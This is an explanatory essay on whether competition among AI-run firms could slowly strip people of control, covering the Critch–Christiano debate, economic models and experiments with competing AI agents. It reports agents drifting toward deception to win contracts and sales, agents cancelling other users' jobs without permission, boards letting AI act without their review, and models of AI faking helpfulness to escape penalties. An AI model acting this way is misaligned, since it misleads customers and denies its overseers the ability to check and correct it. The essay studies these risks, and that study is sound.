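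Critch then described how a board might stop supervising its AI chief executive. At first the directors meet with the AI regularly so they can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law may stop the boards from agreeing to keep them. The payoff table for two firms with a costly safeguard fits this case well if the safeguard is board meetings.

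Christiano thought the system in this example was plainly misaligned. If it keeps the directors happy with each decision while drifting from what they really want, it is doing exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. An aligned system could run the business at full speed and still hand over the profits when the owners asked for them.

Another participant suggested that the two men had different meetings in mind. If a few people can review the system in a couple of days, then a board that skips the review is yielding to competition, as Critch said. If a proper review takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, then the owners never had a system they could check, and Christiano's diagnosis fits better. Nobody knows yet how much work such reviews will take for systems that manage whole companies.

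Christiano pressed Critch on why ruthless firms would win. Critch imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about growth makes one country's economy more productive, and the other country lets a similar group expand so as not to fall behind. He expected the two groups to cooperate more easily than the two countries do, because the groups' aims are simpler. Christiano applied this to widget makers in America and China. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, so he saw no reason for widget makers to cooperate better than governments. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. Two firms that cared about people could make the same deal, so Christiano seems to have had the stronger argument on this point.

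AI systems that are good at business might also arrange a truce themselves. An AI chief executive that foresaw where competition was leading could propose a deal to its rivals that left every board better off. The researcher Carl Shulman put more weight on governments, arguing that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown. He thought their leaders would want to if honest AI advisers told them that they would otherwise die along with everyone else. He compared this to how the same powers have avoided nuclear war, though he granted that America and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

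Shulman's argument is strongest against extinction, because leaders would die too. It is much weaker against a slow loss of influence that leaves presidents and large shareholders comfortable.

### Alignment or coordination?

By the end of the debate, Critch described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano said he broadly agreed. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for an alignment research newsletter, thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make the story implausible.

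They still disagreed about what researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to put a lot of money into alignment anyway, because they want systems that do what they are told. He therefore wanted new researchers to study cooperation. Christiano doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, since a board may be satisfied with a system that passes its audits and only appears to do a good job.

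Some of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned system keeps its owners informed and able to change course whatever its rivals do, then a network of firms using such systems could hardly ruin their owners without the owners knowing. That could happen, though, if an aligned system only has to follow its owners' instructions, including an instruction to stop consulting them. Buyers of AI should want to know which kind of system the seller is offering.

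The factual question is how much owners can understand. Shareholders have never followed most of what their companies do. They rely on directors, auditors and share prices, and at the energy company Enron all three failed to reveal the company's problems until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. An honest AI system that had read every contract could tell owners far more than they learn from an annual report. But owners would need a way to check what it told them. They could perhaps use a second system from another supplier, though both systems might miss the same things.

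### What ownership does not cover

Even if Christiano is right, his argument applies to people as owners, and most people own very little. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of adults held about 2% of the world's wealth and the richest tenth about 76%.

Suppose a country produces €100 billion a year, of which €60 billion goes to wages and €40 billion to owners of capital. The poorer half of its people earn a third of the wages and own 2% of the capital, so they receive €20.8 billion. Automation then triples output to €300 billion, with every AI system obeying its owner, but wages fall to €15 billion and capital income rises to €285 billion. If the poorer half still earn a third of the wages and own 2% of the capital, their income almost halves, to €10.7 billion.

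A 10% tax on income from capital, divided equally among everyone, could more than make up for this. The poorer half would end up with about €24 billion. The fall in wages is also an assumption. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all the work that matters for growth. Wages there settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, which need not be low, although labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. In either case, most people would come to depend on a tax or on shares they don't yet own, and therefore on the politicians who decide about both.

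Owning shares doesn't fully protect people either. A participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. It can also gain by destroying a rival that the same people own. An AI system that faithfully maximised the share price would do both.

Somebody also has to enforce the owner's claim. The Russian state broke up the oil company Yukos after 2003, even though its shareholders held valid shares. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal awarded the majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay. Governments have reasons to respect property even when they dislike the owners, because they want investment and need the taxes it brings. A government that owned most of the AI systems in its country might need outside investors much less, and small shareholders would be poorly placed to resist it.

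Owners who keep all their rights may still have to choose between supervision and market share. Suppose two firms start at the same size. If one has regular board reviews and grows by 8% a year, while its rival has none and grows by 10%, the supervised firm will be 17% smaller than the rival after ten years. Many owners would accept that to know what their company was doing. If the rival instead grows by 40% a year, the supervised firm will be about a thirteenth of the rival's size after ten years, and some of its shareholders will probably have sold long before then.

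Index funds complicate this because they hold shares in nearly every large company. An investor who owns all the rivals gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so she has a reason to want all of them to keep their reviews. That is close to the agreement Critch hoped for. But fund managers compete on low fees and have little money to monitor companies, and competition authorities would scrutinize any fund that told rivals to slow down together.

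### Fewer people in charge

The economist Roger Myerson's analysis applies even if every AI system obeys its owner. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) starts by dividing workers during the pandemic into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home over the internet, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present to look after something or someone. Networkers receive text, data and images, apply judgement, and send out text, data and images in turn. Developers can train AI on examples of this work.

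Earlier inventions mostly had the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscles, but the telegraph and its successors carried information quickly over long distances, which made people who could process it more useful. Over the twentieth century, a growing share of humanity worked in the offices of large organisations. Myerson thinks this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI takes over office work, administration becomes cheaper, and he expects organisations to grow larger with fewer people directing them.

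Roger Myerson fears that such a concentration of power could undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. In the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025), he argues that local democracy holds democracies together. He explains why in his earlier work on federalism. A mayor who spends public money well earns a reputation that can help her win national office, so national leaders face challengers with a record. Local government also deals with schools, roads and clinics, where many of the caretakers work.

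The historical evidence is suggestive at best, because literacy, office work and democracy spread alongside rising incomes and the end of empires. Myerson says only that the middle class "may have contributed". His forecast also depends on robots remaining worse than people at physical work. If robots caught up, caretakers would lose their advantage too.

Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes one possible future that resembles Orwell's *1984* and a more hopeful one in which AI gives ordinary people easy access to knowledge that only experts used to have. A voter could have an AI agent check a minister's claim against the evidence and the minister's statements from years ago, which would take the voter days to do alone. Page expects similar gains for customers who deal with firms. These benefits could reach people who own no shares. However, a voter who catches a minister lying still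 needs an election to do anything about it, so this knowledge helps most where people have kept some power to use it.

### High estimates and their critics

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above 50%. His 2025 Guardian essay, *Better at everything*, restated the paper's case for general readers. He has since argued that alignment would not save democracy, because governments would still stop needing their citizens.

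An estimate that high requires confidence in every step. If each of the argument's five premises has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the conclusion has a 77% chance. At 80% each, it has a 33% chance. The premises are surely not independent, but the comparison shows how two people who both find the argument fairly convincing can reach very different estimates.

Critch's estimate of the risk has risen. In 2021 he saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would race each other this century, surrendering control of their technology until humanity died out. Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, puts the chance of human extinction within about 25 years at 85%. He attributes 35 percentage points of this to a loss of control over AI and 50 to what he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which automated industries come to sustain an economy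 without people. These are rough personal judgements. Critch elsewhere describes 44% as four fifths of the risk from industrial dehumanisation, which would make that risk 55% rather than 50%.

Critch's explanation has changed more than his numbers. He now expects 1% to 10% of people to willingly accept the dehumanisation of the economy and gain power as it proceeds, until they die too. In the 2021 story, all the boards wanted to stop and would have welcomed an enforceable agreement. Like the grocer who cares only about opening branches, people who regard machines as humanity's rightful successors have no reason to sign one. AI systems that obeyed these people would speed up the process. This makes the new version less vulnerable to Christiano's objection, but it requires a small minority to outmanoeuvre everyone else, including governments with their own aligned systems.

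Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sided with Christiano when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. He doubted that the failure it describes is plausible if developers can align each system with its user's intentions at little extra cost. He worried more that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power. People who own no AI could still lose control that way, and preventing it calls for different precautions, such as limits on what a president or chief executive can order a system to do.

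The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that competition punishes caution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, only as fast as organisations and laws can change, and much of people's work to become supervising AI. They also cite Waymo, which had a strong safety record and became the market leader in self-driving cars while less careful rivals failed. It is a good example, but crashes are public and regulators can suspend a permit the same month. Nothing as visible happens to embarrass a company when its directors quietly stop reviewing its decisions.

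Economists often doubt that the change will be fast. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, John Cochrane notes that even the biggest technological changes have left American growth at about 2% or 3% a year. He says "we should be so lucky" about growth of 10% or 15%. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in five years at 15%, so legislatures will have much more time to respond if he is right. But slow growth doesn't guarantee that people will keep their share. Wages could fall relative to profits for decades even if the economy grew by 2% a year throughout.

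*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three views of what AI will do to work: it may eliminate jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. All three could happen at once in different occupations, and Tawil argues that governments have reason to act before they know which will dominate. If AI mostly reshapes jobs, people will keep the power to quit and strike, and a firm that drifted from what its owners want would still have staff who might notice. The dispute between Critch and Christiano matters most where jobs disappear, because people would then have to rely on ownership and voting for the influence that workers' bargaining power gives them now.

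## What do experiments and models of competing AI systems show?

Critch and Christiano argued about companies that did not exist yet, so neither had data to cite. Researchers have since built small markets in which AI systems compete for money, votes or contracts, and recorded how the winners behave. Some of these markets remove agents that fail and copy those that succeed, which was not possible in the experiments on human traders.

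### An arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI agents solve problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a reworded copy of the system prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

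The market had two versions, each run ten times for 25 rounds. One fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. The other had no penalty for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. An agent in that version broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the initial agents used about 309.

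Where mistakes cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where only tokens cost money, agents came to write about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Claude is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also produced wrong answers. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

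No agent could have planned to cut corners. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and they got no feedback and kept no memory between rounds. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the market either. The agents were like Alchian's travellers, who picked their roads at random, so that those who happened to choose a road with petrol seemed to have known where it was.

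Rewording could have changed the agents even without competition, for instance if Claude tends to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrites them. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs, that could be chance. If the rise was real, rewording might explain up to half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes, but probably less, since agents in that market were replaced only about a third as often. Rewording can't explain the collapse in the other market, because it seems to increase accuracy.

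The collapse also depended on the customer paying full price for wrong answers. Anyone who checked a few sums would have stopped buying. The result is more relevant to work that buyers seldom check, such as summaries of long documents. Most companies pay for AI by the token, so they have a reason to prefer prompts that keep answers short. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charged for both tokens and mistakes, which would be closer to most real markets.

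### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty people simulated by another AI model chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other also taught it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version and used a separate AI model to check the messages for false or harmful content.

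The table shows how many percentage points above 50% each trained model's win rate rose, and how many of its messages misrepresented the product or spread disinformation.

| | Harm before training | Winners only: gain | Winners only: harm after | Winners and reasons: gain | Winners and reasons: harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 0.91% | 0.08 | 1.43% | 0.52 | 1.27% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 2.28% | 6.26 | 2.41% | 5.93 | 2.60% |
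| **Elections, Qwen** | 5.70% | 2.41 | 6.97% | 3.04 | 7.23% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 5.08% | 4.16 | 6.41% | 4.87 | 6.41% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 1.66% | 5.44 | 3.97% | 7.51 | 4.79% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 7.78% | 2.82 | 6.64% | 2.43 | 5.53% |

Harm rose in ten of the twelve cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one exception, Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation.

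The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between competitive success and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama made its largest sales gain, its rate of misrepresentation rose by only about 6%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures do belong together. Qwen gained 7.5 points, and its disinformation rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

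Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea of a bargain very well. Misrepresentation rose by more than half under the first method, but Qwen won hardly any more customers, so the false claims don't seem to have helped it sell. The rise was also small in absolute terms, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, and when the checking model reviewed the same pitches from the untrained model three times, its count went as low as seven.

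The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of by life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose, by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three cases out of four. People could also dispute whether more populism is harmful, since some voters want a candidate who attacks the establishment.

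Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's, in 56% of 925 comparisons, which is close to the simulated result. But they only compared descriptions and did not receive the product. A customer who buys a silicone phone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review.

### Bidding for contracts

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, found more lying than El and Zou did. Two AI agents competed for a contract, each with a private description of what it could really do. A client AI model chose between them based on what they said. After one contest, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models in 50 such contests, from technology consulting to retail.

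When the instructions did not mention deception, the agents won 2% to 10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20% to 48% after it. They told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of contests before the rewrite and in 90% to 98% after it, when they also spread their false claims over more of the conversation. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception. But wins rose several times over while lying rose modestly, so much of the gain probably came from something else, such as arguing better or paying more attention to what the client wanted.

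Ying and colleagues also told some agents to become more honest when they rewrote their instructions. One of these, running on Google's Gemini, won every contract. By the paper's count, it made more than five false claims per contest, compared with fewer than four for the version of Gemini without that aim, although it made them in fewer turns. Its success is therefore not proof that honesty helps agents win.

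The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. A single rewrite can't establish that deception is stable in this sense. Testing the claim would require placing a few honest bidders among many liars and seeing whether the honest ones died out over many rounds. The result would probably depend on whether clients could remember which bidders had let them down, and the client in this experiment never saw the finished work.

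### Sharing a budget

Competing AI systems can also produce bad results without deceiving anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user their own AI agent with having a single agent serve everybody. In each setting, the users' agents had to share something scarce. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, patients shared a clinic's calendar, programmers shared a queue for merging code, and friends shared a food order or holiday booking.

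The single agent did better than separate agents in all four settings. In the setting with the computing budget, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result when it ran on Claude Opus 5, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

Many agents did nothing at all, whereas a multipolar trap would lead them to grab too much. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. No agent was responsible for deciding whose work mattered most. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while agents on Opus 5 never did. Groups in which agents interfered with jobs this way usually got more valuable work done than groups in which they didn't.

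Many of the failures had simple remedies. In the food and travel setting, agents often placed the group's order before reading a message that asked for a change. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% then succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the block. In the clinic setting, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

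Such remedies are easiest when one organisation writes the rules for everybody. A hospital can do this for its own calendar, but rival airlines whose agents compete for landing slots would have to agree on who writes the rules. The single agent was also an ideal planner that knew every user's request, had no interests of its own, and raised no concerns about who controlled it.

The scarcity of the shared resource also matters. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decided whether to use a resource without knowing its limited capacity or how many others wanted it. Variety among the agents and an ability to learn could make overload worse when capacity was scarce. The same features brought overload close to zero when capacity was plentiful, so spare capacity helped these agents much as it helps firms.

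### Toy markets and real institutions

These experiments mostly leave out the conditions that keep real sellers honest. The arithmetic market paid for wrong answers, El and Zou's audience could not look anything up, and Ying's client could not sue. The experiments are therefore evidence about trades in which the buyer can't judge quality, but they provide little evidence of how common such trades are. Their results may also depend on how they were designed. When Huber and colleagues ran 45 designs on one question about human behaviour, the results ranged from clear harm to clear improvement, and the AI experiments cover only a handful of designs by separate teams.

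An AI agent with a reworded prompt is also a poor model of a company. A company has owners who may care how it makes its money, employees who can refuse, savings that carry it through a bad year, and a legal duty to keep accounts. Of these, the agents in the arithmetic market had only savings, in the form of a starting balance that lasted most of the early agents about five rounds. Experiments of this kind include no people, so they can't show whether people would lose influence over an institution.

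The toy markets may be more realistic about speed. In the token market, about 10% of the agents went bankrupt each round, which would be an extraordinary rate for companies. But a company running thousands of AI agents could try twenty prompts in the morning and give the cheapest one to all its agents by the evening. Selection among prompts could therefore work much faster than the growth gap between careful and careless firms, which took over a century to matter when each period was a year. A manager who chose prompts by cost alone might unknowingly repeat the arithmetic experiment.

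### Do users select for docile AI?

People choose which AI systems to buy and keep, and they mostly want systems that follow instructions. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this selection is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Farmers bred from the calmer cattle, and AI developers likewise drop models that defy their users. Competition between developers could then make AI more docile. But they accept that AI systems could become very dangerous if those systems began to copy themselves without human supervision.

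In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives another reason for calm. He thinks language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Animals compete for food and territory because their ancestors would have died out otherwise, whereas a language model gets its goals from whoever writes the prompt.

The arithmetic market shows why this is only partly reassuring. Its agents didn't need drives to evolve. They were also docile, answering every request even when nine in ten of their answers were wrong. Breeders who select for one trait also get whatever traits come with it. People who bred pugs for flat faces, for example, also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A system can also please its user at other people's expense, as New York's garages did when they passed cars that polluted too much.

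Domestication also fails if breeders can't recognise the trait they want. In Eicher (2026), *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, each AI model carries a set of traits, and each trait has a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. Models with better test scores leave more copies. When scores and true values were unrelated, about 35% of the traits in the final population were harmful ones that the test had rewarded, compared with none when scores and true values matched perfectly.

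In another version, some traits were good, some were neutral, and some were harmful but as likely to pass the test as the good ones. Harmful traits made up a tenth of the starting pool, but those that passed the test ended up as about a third of the total. This follows largely from how Eicher set up the simulation, since a test that good and harmful traits pass equally often will spread both at the expense of neutral ones. More usefully, deception fell most clearly when the evaluators improved, new traits kept appearing, and the tests kept changing, which makes them harder to pass for the wrong reasons.

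### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model mathematically when selection would favour helpful AI. They consider a lineage of AI systems, meaning many copies that share the same underlying model and equipment. A copy can spend all its earnings on making more copies or use some to help people. Helping slows growth in ordinary times, so one might expect selfish lineages to win.

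Copies of the same AI model can all fail together, for example because of a software flaw or a power shortage. If people then repair the helpful copies first, a lineage that includes some helpful copies will recover faster, even though helping people puts it at a disadvantage in good years.

In each generation, there is a probability p of a shared failure. A share f of a lineage's copies help people, which costs them a fraction c of their earnings. After a failure, people repair a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward helpfulness. H is the number of copies that each human repair saves, A is the number that the lineage saves by itself for each copy it had, and m is the number of new copies that one selfish copy can finance in a normal generation. If people do nothing except repair, the lineage's average growth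 rate is

G(f) = p·ln[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p)·ln[m(1 − cf)].

The first bracket is the lineage's growth factor after a failure, which rises with f if people reward helpfulness better than chance. The second is its growth factor in a normal generation, which falls with f. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single generation with a growth factor of zero ends the lineage, however much it grew before.

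Suppose that failures come once in twenty generations, helping costs 10% of earnings, each copy can finance two in a normal generation, people never make a mistake, and each repair saves one copy. The lineage can't repair itself. After nineteen normal generations and one failure, a lineage that began with one copy would have:

- none left if no copies help people
- about 81,000 if a quarter of them help
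- about 99,000 if half of them help
- about 71,000 if all of them help.

Half is the best share here. In general, the share that grows fastest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)·[(1 − s) + A/H]/(2s − 1),

or zero if that is negative, or one if it is above one. With perfect accuracy and no self-repair, this is simply p/c, or 0.05/0.10.

The formula gives two thresholds. In this example, if the lineage can't repair itself, people must identify helpful copies correctly more than 74% of the time, or selection favours no helpfulness at all. If people never make mistakes, helpfulness disappears once the lineage can repair itself about 53% as well as people can. The two weaknesses together reduce helpfulness more than either does alone, and with 90% accuracy and self-repair at a fifth of the human level, the best share is only 14%. Lo and Zhao regard such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts,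 because nobody can yet estimate most of the numbers.

Selection favours helpfulness much more if people also pay for it in normal times. At 90% accuracy, an extra payment worth 12.5% of a copy's normal earnings would cover the 10% cost, and selection would favour lineages in which every copy helps. This is probably closer to how the AI industry works today, because customers pay for useful systems every month rather than waiting for a breakdown. The insurance argument matters more for help that nobody pays for, such as warning a customer's neighbour about a hazard.

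Punishment is less reliable than payment. Suppose that people restrict the copying of any system that looks selfish, and misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's earnings by 10%, and faking helpfulness well enough to fool everyone reduces them by 15%. A penalty that cuts a system's growth by less than about 12% doesn't deter selfishness. A penalty above about 56% makes faking the best strategy, because systems that really help are sometimes penalized by mistake and successful fakes never are.

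Two things could weaken the insurance over time. AI lineages may get better at repairing themselves, or become so numerous that each receives little human repair. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everybody benefits when AI becomes more helpful, including those who never checked. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Each person has the same reason to leave the checking to others as the fish farmers had to leave the filters to their neighbours.

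Lo and Zhao find that checking can survive if those who do it keep enough of the benefit, but only once enough people already check. Below that number, AI systems respond too little, if at all, so people lose more than they gain by checking. In their model, the habit of checking spreads or dies out over human generations, but a company under pressure to cut costs could drop its checks in its next budget. On the other hand, a government could pay for the checks out of taxes, which the model leaves out.

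Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and selfish activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the shared failures happened, the human population reached lasting growth within ten generations in 52%. Early failures slowed the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to grow. A larger population could repair more AI systems, which made helping more beneficial to those systems.

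## Would human values survive long competition among AI-run institutions?

Lo and Zhao's AI lineages have less reason to help people once they can repair themselves, and institutions directed by AI systems could then compete for centuries with little human labor. Several writers have asked how much of what people care about would survive. They mostly judge this by what people would want on reflection rather than what they want now, and they think most people would want a future with joy, leisure, friendship and consciousness. Most of the technology they discuss doesn't exist yet, so they rely on arguments and historical comparisons and have almost no data.

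### Minds that can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined that scientists learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer before they learn to write equally intelligent software from scratch. The simulated brain, which he calls an upload, would think and work like the original person and be easy to copy.

His example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as the copy would find its life worth living. In an illustration with invented figures, lawyers earn €100,000 a year, and she thinks a copy's life would be worth living on €10,000, which also has to cover the rent on its computer. She then has a reason to allow more copies until lawyers' pay has fallen to about €10,000. Other lawyers may find this appalling and refuse to copy themselves, but one willing lawyer can fill the whole market with copies.

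Copying would also speed up the evolution of values. Hanson argues that people's taste for comfort, leisure and friendship helped their ancestors have descendants, and that the modern world has changed too fast for evolution to catch up. A human population that doubles every 25 years takes about 250 years to grow a thousandfold, while a population of uploads that doubled every month would take about ten months. Uploads who liked making copies, and didn't mind a hard or short life, could soon outnumber the others.

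Hanson expects most uploads to be glad to be alive and total wealth to rise, and he would rather tax uploads than delay them. In his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), emulated people work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, and most are copies that last for only one short task. According to a passage quoted in Econlib (2016), almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at about that level. In another post for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mainly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, employers' choices about whom to copy could eliminate much of what people value before evolution has any effect.

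The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which describes two scenarios. In the first, humour, art and play disappear. They may have evolved partly as ways to show off one's health and wit, but they waste working time if employers can inspect minds directly, so the most competitive life might be non-stop drudgery. In the second, an uploaded human mind stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a specialised module, then rents others for language and eventually for making decisions. The economy ends up consisting of modules that trade with one another, perhaps none of them conscious. Bostrom later called such a society a "Disneyland without children".

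That scenario can happen only if consciousness uses resources that a rival could save by doing without it. If every mind that can plan and keep track of its own thinking is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing the abilities that help institutions win. Nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical precedent is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them, and they tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. But early farmers were also worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and nobody was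 in a position to decide for humanity whether to make the change.

Assadi accepts that present-day societies often ignore competitive pressure. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them richer. But he gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. Like Alexander, he thinks population growth could end today's plenty by pushing incomes back towards subsistence. He also argues that technology now changes conditions too quickly for any one way of organising a society to drive out the others. If invention slows down, selection will have more time to eliminate less competitive forms of society.

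Assadi points out that an evolutionary future need not be bad. Farming made life worse for many generations but also led to cities, writing and eventually modern medicine. Those benefits took several thousand years to arrive, though, so the example offers little encouragement to people who would live through the early generations of such a change.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reply to the pessimists is the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) defines it as the claim that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The name comes from a game theory argument, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one,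 the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts.

If people start with 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with alien goals start with 1%, the assumption implies that people will end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. A firm that wants to fill the world with paperclips and a firm that wants to fill it with hospitals can both spend a long time raising money, buying machines and using the best AI they can get, and differ only in what they finally build. By this reasoning, the generous owner in Christiano's debate with Critch could keep her share of the economy by reinvesting as much as everyone else and doing her good works later.

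In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three things that this argument depends on: labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often combines all three, as when a baker works to make his own life better. Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly lose to AI in the long run, but AI systems could still be directed by human values and work for people's benefit.

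The case made by Hanson and Bostrom is weaker if the workers are AI systems with separate owners. Their uploads are workers who also want things for themselves, so an upload that takes a holiday gets less done than one that doesn't. The owner of an AI system can take a holiday without reducing the system's output. Leisure and joy then use resources only when the owner spends on them, and she can delay that spending until it no longer affects the competition.

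The assumption protects people only in proportion to what they already have, however, which for the poorest half of adults is very little.

It also requires owners to let their AI systems compete well. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the programmer and writer Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes, and that an AI which respects those mistakes will do worse than one which doesn't. An owner might hear that car companies are profitable and tell her AI to start one. If it obeys, she may lose her money to rivals who leave such choices to their AI. Christiano answered that she should instead tell it to make money and to keep her in control of the company and its profits.

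Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings had described AI systems that served much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes to show the systems were safe and on broad ones to show they could compete. Christiano said the narrow systems were steps in training, and the final system would serve what its owner would prefer on reflection. That may be a good description of what owners should want, but an owner who can't follow her AI's strategy also can't easily tell whether it is serving her reflective preferences. Critch's boards had the same difficulty when they stopped holding meetings.

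Christiano himself worried that some people may hand their resources to a badly understood AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The AI's values, whatever they turn out to be, would then have a larger share of the future than the initial 1%.

### A rival that wants only to grow

Carlsmith thinks good goals might be a competitive handicap even if anyone could cheaply build an AI that pursued exactly the goals they chose. His hardest case is a rival he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would agree to avoid a wasteful race, because waste would leave less metal for paperclips. But a locust, like a grocer who cares only about opening more branches, would have no reason to agree.

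Carlsmith imagines a race to settle space in which locusts burn each galaxy they reach to travel perhaps 1% faster to the next. A simple calculation shows how much 1% could matter. Let two civilisations start a distance d apart and spread in all directions, with each keeping whatever it reaches first. The slower one gets furthest by heading directly away from the faster one. By the time it has travelled a distance r, the faster one has travelled 1.01r, and it draws level when

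1.01r = r + d, so r = 100d.

If the two civilisations start ten light-years apart, the slower one gets no further than 1,000 light-years, about a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way, and the locusts take everything beyond that. But if burning resources raises speed by only one part in a trillion, the cut-off is ten trillion light-years away. The expansion of the universe puts anything that distant permanently out of reach, so both civilisations would get nearly equal shares.

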